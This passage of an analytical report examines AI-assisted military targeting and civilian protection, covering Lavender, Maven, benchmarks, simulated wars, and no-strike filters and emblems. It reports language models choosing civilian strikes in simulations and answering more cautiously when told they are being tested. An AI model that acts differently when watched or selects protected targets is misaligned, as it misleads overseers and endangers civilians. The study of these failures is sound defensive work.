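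That calculation depends on what "90 per cent accurate" meant. It's right if analysts sampled people whom Lavender had flagged and found that nine in ten were members of an armed group. If the system instead classified 90 per cent of the whole population correctly, most of the people on its list could be civilians. In an invented population of one million that includes 30,000 fighters, such a system could correctly flag 27,000 fighters and wrongly flag 97,000 civilians. The account in Ynetnews fits a sample of flagged people better, but it doesn't give the sample size or explain how analysts decided that a prediction was correct. If they counted anyone loosely connected to Hamas as a correct result, the share of people who were not lawful targets could have been well above 10 per cent.

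In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is a terrorist. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The Washington Times (2024) reported the denial on 3 April.

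The reply doesn't address the 10 per cent figure or offer another. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military also doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two accounts of the technology are fairly close, because software that cross-references intelligence about people could also score them. They differ most on what analysts did with the output. If analysts investigated every name, they could correct the errors in a database that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, but if they mostly approved what they were given, as the press's sources allege, the targeting itself would have a similar error rate. RUSI found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use, and noted +972's claim that the army considered the error rate tolerable.

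### Two places treated as one

Software that combines reports from many sources has to determine which of them describe the same place. It might compare names, coordinates and dates, and merge two reports if their match score is above some threshold. A low threshold will sometimes cause it to merge reports of a depot and a clinic, while a high one will leave two records of the same hospital unconnected, so the record marking it as protected doesn't appear beside the one listing it as a target.

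Suppose an informant reports ammunition in a building on Harbour Road, with coordinates that could be wrong by 40 metres. A depot and a clinic stand 30 metres apart there, and the reported point is slightly closer to the clinic. Software that picks the nearest building attaches the report to the clinic. The report is true and the database entries for both buildings are correct, but the clinic now has a record of military use. An analyst who sees only the merged file has no obvious reason to doubt the match.

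The evidence for this kind of error comes mostly from cases without modern AI. In Belgrade, an officer assigned the right address to the wrong building. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the plane a fighter. A common explanation is that a crew member's equipment was still set to the airport the plane had left, and picked up the signal of a military aircraft there. If so, the crew attributed a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

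A system can also recommend a prohibited target by linking a person to the wrong building. In +972's report on Lavender, archived by the AI Incident Database, an intelligence officer said that the army bombed suspected operatives in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option". Even if a target was correctly identified, his address could be wrong, for instance because he had moved or someone else now had his phone. The strike would then hit a family with no connection to him.

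### A score that lets military value outweigh protection

A ranking system needs some way to combine a target's usefulness with the chance that it is protected. One simple method is to subtract a penalty:

*score = military value − 100 × chance that the site is protected*

In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

| Site | Military value | Chance that it is protected | Penalty | Score | With a 5% limit |
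|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30% | 30 | 60 | Held back |
| B | 50 | 1% | 1 | 49 | Ranked first |

The software ranks Site A first even though there is nearly one chance in three that it is a school or hospital. It calculated the scores correctly, but its designers set it to prefer sites with high scores, and the 30-point penalty was too small to offset A's higher value.

A larger penalty would solve the problem only for these two sites, because a valuable enough target can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the designers raised the multiplier from 100 to 140, B would narrowly outscore A, 48.6 to 48. But a site with a value of 200 and the same 30 per cent chance of being protected would score 158, higher than both.

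A hard constraint, such as holding back every site with more than a 5 per cent chance of being protected, would remove A from the ranking whatever its value. This fits the law better, because military advantage cannot make a civilian object a lawful target. A penalty is better suited to harm to civilians near a lawful target, which the proportionality rule requires commanders to weigh against military advantage. A designer who had heard only that the law "balances" civilian harm against military gain might use a penalty for protected sites too.

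A hard constraint still depends on the estimate it uses. If a stale record leads the software to put a school's chance of being protected at 1 per cent, the school passes. Even if the estimates are accurate, 20 sites that each have a 4.9 per cent chance of being protected would all pass, and on average about one of them would be protected. So the limit can remove doubtful sites from the ranking, but staff still have to verify the ones that remain.

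There is no public account of how Maven or Israel's Gospel combines military value with the chance of protection. Penalty scoring is therefore a known hazard of this type of software but not a documented cause of any strike. The same hazard can arise without software if superiors judge people by the number of targets they produce. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets".

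### A rule that never reaches the software

The restrictions on an operation are spread across legal manuals, rules of engagement, target lists and orders that may change daily. Software can apply only the restrictions that somebody has put into its code, data or instructions. A rule may be missing because nobody loaded the latest order, or it may be too narrow. For example, a rule that blocks every record with a school category code would miss a school like Northgate's if the school had no record of its own.

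A system can also fail to give a language model the rules it needs. Many systems search a separate store of documents for passages relevant to each request and add them to the model's instructions, a method called retrieval. Suppose a planner asks for ways to disable the depot on Harbour Road, which is in the old town. The search might return the rules about depots but miss yesterday's order to avoid the old town, because the order doesn't mention Harbour Road. The model would then draft a plan without taking the order into account.

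*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a system that helps to guard a checkpoint, six marked critical and four high priority. The rule to only observe and report when non-combatants may be present is only high priority. If another developer saved space by sending the model just the critical rules, they would omit this one. None of the ten mentions schools or hospitals, which may be fine for a checkpoint but would be a serious gap if someone reused the list to plan air strikes.

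Language models can often pass a test on the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The two best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, answered 95.4 per cent correctly. One sample question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what restricts it, and the correct answer restates the proportionality rule. But each question had only three possible answers, and the sample question makes clear that it is about civilian harm, which a planner's request might not do.

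Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *WARBENCH*, giving nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asking them to recommend what to do. Models that were better at identifying the legal limits in a scenario were also much better at respecting them. They infer that most violations came from failing to notice a limit. Five of the models could reason step by step before answering, which raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

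The researchers then deleted parts of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6's decisions scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with the full text, 0.74 with 40 per cent of the information missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. The scores did not measure legality. Li and colleagues also read the answers and found that models tended not to ask for the missing facts or become more cautious. When information about terrain and nearby civilians was gone but troop numbers remained, the models often compared only the numbers. A model may therefore produce a confident plan without noticing that a restriction is missing.

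### Facts invented, dropped or misread in a target file

Albergotti reported in March 2026 that Maven used language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents quickly. A summary can introduce an error even when the original documents are right. Suppose an intelligence report reads: "Building 4 housed troops until 2021. Residents say a clinic has since opened there, but this is unconfirmed." A model could get it wrong in several ways:

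- It could omit the clinic and report that Building 4 houses troops.
- It could misread the date and report that troops arrived in 2021.
- It could add that recent imagery confirms the military use, although no such imagery exists.

The omission may be the hardest to catch. A reviewer can look for the imagery and find that there isn't any, but a summary that leaves out the clinic gives the reviewer no reason to look for one.

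Contradictory reports are especially risky. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48, a much larger drop than when the same share was missing. Models tended to choose one version arbitrarily and ignore the conflict. If, for example, a database listed a building as a barracks and an analyst's note described it as a school, staff would need to see both.

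The US Air Force has tested AI tools that draft plans rather than only summarise information. Breaking Defense reported in September 2025 that, in one experiment, AI tools produced courses of action in about ten seconds, and some 30 times as many as human planners. Major General Robert Claude said that not all of them were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. The Air Force reported much better results from a later trial in the same 2025 series, in which 97 per cent of the best-performing software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes.

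That second result is impressive, but it compares the best software with human planners in general. It also measures whether a plan would work, not whether its targets are lawful. A plan to bomb a school could use the right aircraft and sensor and enough fuel. The trials suggest that a tired officer may find errors in AI-drafted plans hard to spot, since a plan with one unsuitable sensor looks much like a good one.

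Language models are known to hallucinate, or produce false statements, but no public evidence shows that a hallucinated fact in a target file led to an attack on a protected place. Target files are secret, so outsiders would have difficulty finding such evidence even if it existed.

### What language models chose in simulated wars

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would attack if they could choose. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a fictional 14-turn air war. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. The menu included five kinds of military target, five dual-use targets such as ports and power facilities, and five civilian targets. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea,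 Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 actions per simulation, so civilian strikes made up at most 1.4 per cent of possible actions, even for Llama. But stale records, poor images and wrong addresses can't explain those strikes, because the menu made clear what was being attacked. It described the attack on a refugee camp as one that would cause "extensive civilian harm".

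Civilian strikes also became more common as the simulated wars went on. Across all three models, the share of turns with at least one rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four turns to 10.9 per cent in the next five. If real planning tools behaved similarly, a test of only the first few turns would miss some of the problem. The region made much less difference than the choice of model. With only 30 simulations per model, smaller differences, such as the gap in civilian strikes between GPT-4o and Gemini, could be chance.

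The dual-use figures are harder to interpret because a power station or port may be a lawful target, and the simulation didn't include enough facts to judge whether each attack was proportionate. Drinkall treats these strikes as a legal grey area, not as violations.

He acknowledges other limitations. Half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged violence, and there was no comparison with human players. The models played governments in a war that one of those governments had started, whereas a decision support system advises staff who have their own orders and lawyers. The main text includes a commercial airport among the civilian targets, but the list of actions has a school instead. This discrepancy makes the study's estimates of civilian casualties less reliable, since each type of target had its own casualty value. The experiment is good evidence that general-purpose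 models can knowingly select civilian targets, but it can't be used to predict how often a military system would do so.

The three models are also old by now. The closest test of newer ones is Li and colleagues' WARBENCH, which has a different design and so can't show whether models have improved on Drinkall's results. It measured how often a model's recommendation complied with the legal limits in a scenario:

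| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0% to 38.5% | 0.7% to 1.5% |

Even the best model broke a legal limit about once in every 12 opportunities. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations, second to disproportionate force at 38 per cent. The small models, which can run on a laptop in the field, frequently recommended direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without indicating that these were protected. Compressing these models to save memory made them worse, with Llama 3.2's compliance dropping from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

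Refusals were a poor sign of legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often when it answered. The commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union.

These percentages warrant some caution. Three language models graded the answers against checklists written by experts in military law, and all three were also among the models tested. The researchers compared the models' grades with those of human experts on 27 scenarios and reported a strong correlation. They say they ran all their tests in January and February 2026, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.4 until 5 March, so some detail of their account must be wrong. The large gap between the small models and the rest is probably real, but a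 difference of three or four points between two leading models may not be.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the time, he added a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.8 to almost zero.

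The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims did for the other three. Adding the sentence raised the number of models most affected by civilian victims from three to 12, mainly because the chance of success and public support had less influence, not because the models consistently gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin stresses that this isn't proof of deception, and starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target. But if staff tested a targeting assistant with prompts that obviously looked like a test, they could get a safer result than they would see in use.

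### How volume turns a small error rate into many errors

Most of these faults are probably rare for any one target, but AI allows staff to consider many more targets. The number of mistakes that get through depends on three things:

*remaining errors = nominations × error rate × share of errors that review misses*

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 0.5 per cent of them, or five, are protected places wrongly recorded as military. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of these errors, one remains. If they rush and catch only 60 per cent, two remain, so the number of protected places the force might attack has doubled even though the software is no worse than before.

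More nominations leave more errors after review. With 2,000 nominations and the hurried review, four errors remain, four times as many as in the first case. The calculation also assumes that review catches the same share of every kind of error, but reviewers who consult the same faulty record as the software would catch fewer of the errors that record causes.

Real operations have reached this scale. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours early in recent operations, and that Grok, a language model from the company xAI, generated 2,000 of them. They also mention a Pentagon goal of generating up to 1,000 targets an hour. The figures are second-hand, and "generated" could mean anything from finding a target to completing the paperwork for it. At the invented error rate of 0.5 per cent, 5,000 targets would include 25 errors before review and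 ten after a hurried review.

AI can increase the number of target nominations without reducing safety. If it did routine work and staff spent the time saved on checking, they could catch a larger share of errors. A system that halved the error rate could double the number of nominations without adding mistakes. Commanders choose how to use the extra capacity. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post in a story carried by the NZ Herald that Israel appeared to have accepted more civilian casualties per strike in Gaza while AI was speeding up targeting. In his view, the combination led to a higher death toll.

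### When AI could find protected places that people miss

People make many targeting mistakes without AI. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. A tool could save lives if it made fewer such mistakes than people do, even if it was far from perfect.

Such a tool would be most useful when the evidence exists but nobody has time to look for it. Albergotti points out that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and that Reuters found the Minab school by searching Iranian business listings. Software could run both checks on every target on a list overnight. At Minab, the image comparison might have detected the new walls and the separate entrance, and the search might have found the school's name.

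Using AI to search for protected places is also safer than using it to nominate targets, because false alarms in the search do less harm. Suppose that 1,000 proposed targets include five protected places, and that a search tool finds four of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful targets. Staff would have to re-examine about 54 sites. That would take time and might delay some lawful attacks, but it would give them a good chance of sparing four schools or hospitals. The main danger is that they would stop examining the other roughly 946 sites, one of which is protected.

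The evidence that AI does this well in practice is much weaker than the argument for it. Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error is an untested judgement. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its AI tools had "minimised collateral damage" and raised accuracy, but the NZ Herald's version of the story contains no data to support the claim. RUSI accepts only that machine learning could, in theory, make analysts' decisions much more accurate.

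The Pentagon's August 2022 action plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk, and the department later hired about 166 people for the wider effort. Crootof writes that under Hegseth the department scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions.

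## Writing the restrictions into software

Engineers can build some of the checks that staff make by hand into the targeting software itself. There are four main designs, and one system could use all of them:

| Design | Inputs | Rule | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List filter | The nominated site, the target lists and the records behind them | Compare the site with the lists and test the evidence | Pass, refer or block | A false record can look sound |
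| Formal rules | Orders written as logic, and facts about the situation | Allow an act only if the rules permit it | Allow, deny or escalate | Somebody has to supply the right facts |
| Emblem detector | Images or signals from the site | Stop if a protective sign is present | Abort or continue | Most civilian buildings have no sign |
| AI re-check | The intelligence behind a target | Search for facts that would disqualify it | A warning | It can miss facts, and staff can ignore it |

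### A filter that the recommending model cannot change

A list filter is a fairly small program between the system that recommends targets and the people who receive its recommendations. Every nomination has to go through it. The filter checks the nominated site against the current lists and records, then returns a result with the reasons for it. The recommending model can't edit the lists, the rules or the result.

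A separate filter helps because a language model may never be instructed to avoid schools, and in a ranking system a high military value may outweigh a penalty. The filter applies the same rule to every site, whatever its score.

Designers can lose the separation between the filter and the AI without noticing. If the filter takes a building's function from a summary written by a language model, and the summary leaves out a clinic, the filter will miss it. The filter therefore needs to read the original records. It also needs the coordinates that the crew will use, which in Kunduz were not those of the intended target. It is safest to run the filter at nomination, whenever a list changes, and on the final aimpoint.

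### Default-allow and default-deny

A default-allow filter passes every target unless it finds a match on the no-strike list. A default-deny filter holds every target unless there is positive, recent evidence of military use. Both hold a known hospital, but they differ on an unlisted building that nobody has looked at for years. The default-allow filter passes it, while the default-deny filter holds it because there is no recent evidence that it is military.

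In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 proposed targets are protected places. A default-allow filter passes 998 targets, 18 of them wrongly. If 70 per cent of the 980 lawful targets have recent evidence behind them, and one protected place also does because somebody misread a photograph, a default-deny filter passes 687 targets, one of them wrongly. It holds the other 313, of which 294 are lawful. If each held target takes one person an hour to check, the batch would occupy about 26 people for a 12-hour shift. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the trade-off between passing protected places and holding lawful targets.

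Waiting for fresh evidence would be a real drawback for a commander who wants a large opening attack. Most of the delay would affect fixed buildings that have been on target lists for years, which is where stale records do the most harm. A rocket launcher that a drone is watching would face little delay, because the drone is already supplying fresh evidence.

Default-deny also fits the law better, because a default-allow filter reverses the presumption of civilian use that the Pentagon adopted in 2023.

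### A filter with three outcomes

A filter that could only pass or block would handle doubtful cases badly, so a third outcome sends them to a person. In simplified form:

```
function check(target):

    if the aimpoint is inside a no-strike outline
       or the target and a no-strike entry are the same facility:
        return BLOCK and name the entry

    reasons = empty list

    if the latest copy of the lists is unavailable:
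        add "lists may be out of date"
    if a protected place is inside the target or too close to it:
        add "protected place at risk"
    if the target is on the restricted list:
        add "conditions apply"

    evidence = reports that THIS building is in military use,
               with an observation date within AGE_LIMIT

    if evidence is empty:
        add "no recent evidence of military use"
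    if evidence comes from fewer than two independent sources:
        add "not independently confirmed"
    if any record, note or image suggests civilian use:
        add "records disagree"

    if reasons is empty: return PASS
    otherwise:           return REFER with reasons
```

The filter checks whether a target is blocked before it checks whether its lists are current. If the order were reversed, an outdated list could cause a known hospital to be referred instead of blocked. "Too close" refers to the distance rule that staff use in the proximity check. A pass only sends the target on to the usual human review.

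The age check has to use the date on which somebody observed the building. If it used the date when the database entry was last edited, correcting a spelling could make a nine-year-old description look a day old. If there is no observation date, the filter refers the target. This could produce many referrals at first, because the standard columns of a no-strike list don't include an observation date and many target records may lack one too.

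To check sources, the filter needs a record of where each report came from. In the circular review before the Belgrade bombing, software that counted matching records would have found two sources, but only one if each entry had cited the report it was based on.

The agreement check covers only records the filter can read, so it would have missed the analyst's 2019 note on the Minab site. The age check might still have referred the school, because by most accounts the evidence of military use was years old.

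Here is how the filter would treat five invented targets:

| Target | What the filter finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate Primary School, correctly listed | Its own no-strike entry | Block |
| Northgate Barracks, with the aimpoint on a vehicle shed | A listed school inside the compound | Refer |
| The school building, recorded only as part of the barracks | No evidence about this particular building | Refer |
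| A rocket launcher that a drone and a ground observer saw this morning | Nothing against it | Pass |
| An unlisted clinic, with a misplaced informant's report and a misread photograph | Two recent sources and no conflict | Pass, wrongly |

The result for the third target depends on the word "this" in the pseudocode. If evidence about the compound counted as evidence about every building in it, recent pictures of soldiers at the gate would be enough for the school to pass the check. The fifth target passes even though its evidence is wrong, because that evidence is recent and comes from two sources.

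A force also has to control changes to the settings. If 300 referrals are waiting on the night before an attack, the quickest way to clear them is to change the age limit from 90 days to ten years. A force could prevent this by requiring the same approval to change a setting as to change the no-strike list, and by recording who made each change.

There must also be a lawful way to lift a block, because the list can be wrong and a protected place can become a military objective. The software should require the responsible commander to change the list entry first and record the time and the reason, as American procedure already does in ordinary cases. An override button would turn the block into another warning. The exception for troops under fire from a listed building should still apply, so the software shouldn't prevent them from using their weapons.

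### The ethical governor

The idea of a separate program that can veto an attack predates today's AI. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. From the late 2000s they developed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. This module was separate from the one that chose targets and was designed to keep any use of lethal force within the law of war, the rules of engagement and the limits of proportionality.

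Arkin's governor received a proposed attack, the available evidence about the situation, and a set of constraints. It permitted the attack only if at least one constraint called for it and none forbade it, so by default it blocked any attack that no order covered. Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because the rules of engagement protected cemeteries. Arkin later rebuilt the design for healthcare, where it monitored interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Neither version shows how a governor would perform on real intelligence in a war.

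*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) explains the appeal of hard constraints. If a program always satisfies a constraint, it is mathematically certain never to reach the state that the constraint rules out. It can also report which constraint prevented an action, which a program that relies on a score can't do nearly as well. But the certainty applies only to the program's description of the world. A designer can prove that the program will never approve a target coded as a school, but it could still approve a school that has been miscoded as a barracks.

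*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues against Arkin that before the governor can apply a rule, something has to classify the situation correctly, which requires drawing fine distinctions between real events. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the design, because every rule in the governor depends on that classification.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticizes the governor as a bottleneck, because it only restrains attacks that another module has already generated, and faults it for being unable to learn without human adjustment. Both features are advantages in a no-strike filter. A filter that can only remove targets can't nominate a bad one. If it learned from staff decisions, a month of hurried approvals could train it to accept old records.

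### Orders as logic and as code

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, gives designers a more precise way to write such constraints. It adds operators for what an agent must do (O), may do (P) and must not do (F). A simplified set of rules for hospitals might be:

```
1.  F attack(x)   if hospital(x)
2.  P attack(x)   if hospital(x) and harmful_use(x)
                  and warning_ignored(x)          [overrides 1]
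3.  O cancel(x)   if attack_under_way(x) and rule 1 still applies
```

Rules 1 and 2 contradict each other unless the logic gives one priority over the other. Defeasible logics do this by letting an exception override a general rule, much as lawyers do when they read a statute. Rule 3 sets out what the force must do once somebody has broken rule 1, as the gunship crew in Kunduz had. Simple versions of deontic logic handle duties of this kind poorly, which is one reason researchers have developed so many variants.

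Most practical work has been on civilian law. Guido Governatori and colleagues have written Queensland's traffic rules on overtaking in a defeasible deontic logic, so that software can check a vehicle's manoeuvres against them. A related movement, rules as code, publishes legislation in a form that computers can run. French researchers designed a programming language, Catala, for this purpose. When they used Catala to encode the rules on family benefits, they found a mistake in the government's software.

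These projects show that formal rules can handle exceptions and expose errors in older programs. But the facts they depend on are easier to establish, since a car can measure its speed and a benefits office can ask for a payslip. The difficult part of applying the hospital rules is deciding whether "harmful_use" is true, and the rules require that answer as an input.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

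*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a much broader scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, for AI agents in business, government and defence. A registry entry would tie each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. For a military system, the rules of engagement, targeting directives and mission plan would become digital instruments attached to that entry.

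A planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and add programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule that specifies a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom to notify. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the proposed action against the clauses and allows it, denies it, or escalates it to a named commander with the details attached. For some kinds of attack, the plan could require several officers to approve separately, each through their own interlock, so that one compromised component couldn't authorise force alone.

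In a coalition, allied systems could store each country's targeting limits, and the interlocks on both sides would apply them when one ally passes a target to another. A drone that loses contact would keep its authority only within the area, period and target types set beforehand in its plan.

The worked military example is a fictional exercise in which an unarmed drone searches for people in the mountains. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone and stop it from manoeuvring outside its plan, even without a radio link. Two more run on a remote system and check the drone's records once contact resumes. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions. The architecture is therefore a detailed design with no published evidence that it works in targeting.

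The interlock would also give only limited protection against bad intelligence. It would refuse data whose origin or digital fingerprint fails verification. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so the check would catch an entry that an enemy had tampered with. But an old record that lists a school as a naval facility would pass both checks if the proper agency wrote it and nobody has altered it since. The system would at least log which version of the record each attack relied on, which would help investigators.

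### Signs that a weapon can read

Protective signs are displayed at the site itself, unlike lists and orders, which come from the attacker's side. Signs could in principle let the attacker correct a mistake in the last seconds before impact, but only if the attacker's sensors can detect them. The crews in Kunduz and Gaza saw none in the dark.

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed minimally just AI, or MinAI. They contrast it with a maximal version, such as Arkin's governor, that would try to make every ethical judgement in an attack. A minimal system would look only for things that a weapon clearly must not hit, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, and would call off the attack if it recognised one. People would remain responsible for choosing the target.

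There is a strong case for adding a detector that stops an attack when it recognises a protective sign such as a red cross. The detector cannot start an attack, and if it misses a sign, the weapon does what it would have done anyway. The argument fails only if people become less careful because they expect the detector to catch their mistakes. Suppose that staff wrongly send weapons towards five marked hospitals. A detector that recognises 60 per cent of the signs would reduce the number of hospitals hit from five to two. If staff became less careful and made 15 such mistakes, six hospitals would be hit, one more than if there had been no detector.

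Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose signs that don't depend on a clear view. In their scheme for a fixed site such as a hospital, the steps are:

1. The hospital sends out a radar signal.
2. The weapon receives it and works out the hospital's position, using GPS to establish its own.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered there.
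4. It sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off and steers away.

Requiring several confirmations makes the sign harder to fake, but the hospital loses its protection if any one of them fails. Suppose the radar signal, the database link and the tag each work 90 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and fail independently. All three would then work at once only about 73 per cent of the time. If any one of them were enough to stop the attack, the hospital would be protected 99.9 per cent of the time, but an enemy would need to fake only one. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide what to do when a signal is missing. That is sensible for a weapon with a working link to its operator, but the same jamming that blocks the database may also block that link.

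The plan also needs new equipment on both sides. Weapons would need extra sensors, and armies would have to refit or retire older weapons. A tag's range can be from a few metres to several kilometres, and walls or other radio traffic can reduce it. The proposal describes how such a system could work but doesn't report a trial on a weapon.

For people on the move, Hinck and colleagues reverse the idea by proposing a tag on every portable weapon. An attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected, which is default-deny applied to people. This would protect civilians without requiring them to carry anything, but every manufacturer and army would have to take part, and a fighter could gain protection by removing the tag from a rifle.

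### The Red Cross digital emblem

The digital emblem of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would mark computers and networks, such as a hospital's patient-record server, so that people who carry out cyber operations can recognise and spare them. It would not mark buildings to protect them from missile strikes.

Technical work on digital emblems is further along than work on radar beacons. In 2023 Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published a design called ADEM, in which protected organisations issue digitally signed emblems and authorities such as states vouch for the signers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems that aims for a common format that different countries' software could read.

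Attackers have a reason not to check for an emblem if checking reveals their presence. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) addresses this with a token that attackers can verify without revealing the check to the marked device. The work includes a prototype and proofs in Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols. The proofs cover only the protocol, so they can't show that an armed force would check.

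If aid organisations used the same kind of signature for the locations they reported, a targeting filter could automatically reject forged or altered entries. It still couldn't detect when an honest organisation had typed the wrong coordinates.

### False signs and missing signs

Armed forces can misuse a protective sign by putting it on an ammunition store. Additional Protocol I forbids improper use of the red cross, and feigning protected status to kill, injure or capture an enemy is perfidy, a serious violation. Signs can still be false despite the ban, but software can limit the damage by pausing the attack or referring it for review when it detects a sign, so that a commander who has good evidence of deception can still examine the case. Under some of these proposals, the software instead aborts the attack automatically, which means every false sign it detects will stop an attack until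 somebody changes the software. Soldiers who lose comrades to such a trick may start to ignore real signs.

A sign meant to protect a hospital, such as a beacon that identifies it to passing weapons, can also help an attacker who wants to hit it. Some doctors in Syria feared that sharing coordinates would carry this risk. A beacon would be even easier to find, so a hospital would need to be able to turn it off.

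Most protected people and places carry no emblem, which is the largest gap in emblem detection. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge this for non-combatants and propose using image recognition to identify people who are wounded, unarmed or surrendering. That brings back the problem of misread images, since a soldier lying in ambush can look much like a wounded one. Ordinary homes and markets have no emblem, and the red cross is reserved mainly for medical services and the Red Cross movement, so the school in Minab could not properly have displayed it. An emblem detector is therefore a default-allow check, and a filter should never count a missing emblem as evidence that a building is military.

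### Maven's search for disqualifying facts

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a different kind of check to Maven. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target to "identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions have already caught some anomalies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

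Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, confirmed in an interview on 11 October that the company had added something of this kind (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* quotes him as saying that Palantir had built "additional AI that actually double checks more of the work" beyond the part of the process that the company owns. He also called Bloomberg's account of reliance on Maven wrong, said human error probably caused the strike, and advised waiting for the investigation.

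This is a promising change of direction. Most targeting software looks for reasons to attack a site, and a search for disqualifying facts could turn up a school's web page or a new wall in a satellite image. But the public evidence comes from the company and one anonymous source, and it leaves out almost everything needed to judge the function:

- It isn't clear which sources the function can search. If it reads only the main database, it would still miss a note in an unconnected tool.
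- Neither account says whether a warning stops a target or merely appears beside it, where commanders could set it aside, as they reportedly did before Minab.
- "Some anomalies" could mean three schools or three spelling mistakes, and nobody has said how many errors the function missed.
- Nobody has said whether it checks every target or only those that staff select.

Palantir also has a commercial reason to publicise it. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection as anticipating the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. The function may still work, but this is a reason to want figures from a source other than Palantir.

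Sankar told CBS that AI makes safety checks more consistent, and that one person can now do in four hours what once took 50 people two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that cuts the work from 4,000 hours to four. Much of the time saved may have been spent on copying and formatting. But some of those 50 people might also have recognised that a target was a school, and the new check has to catch such mistakes without them.

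### Judgements that are hard to encode

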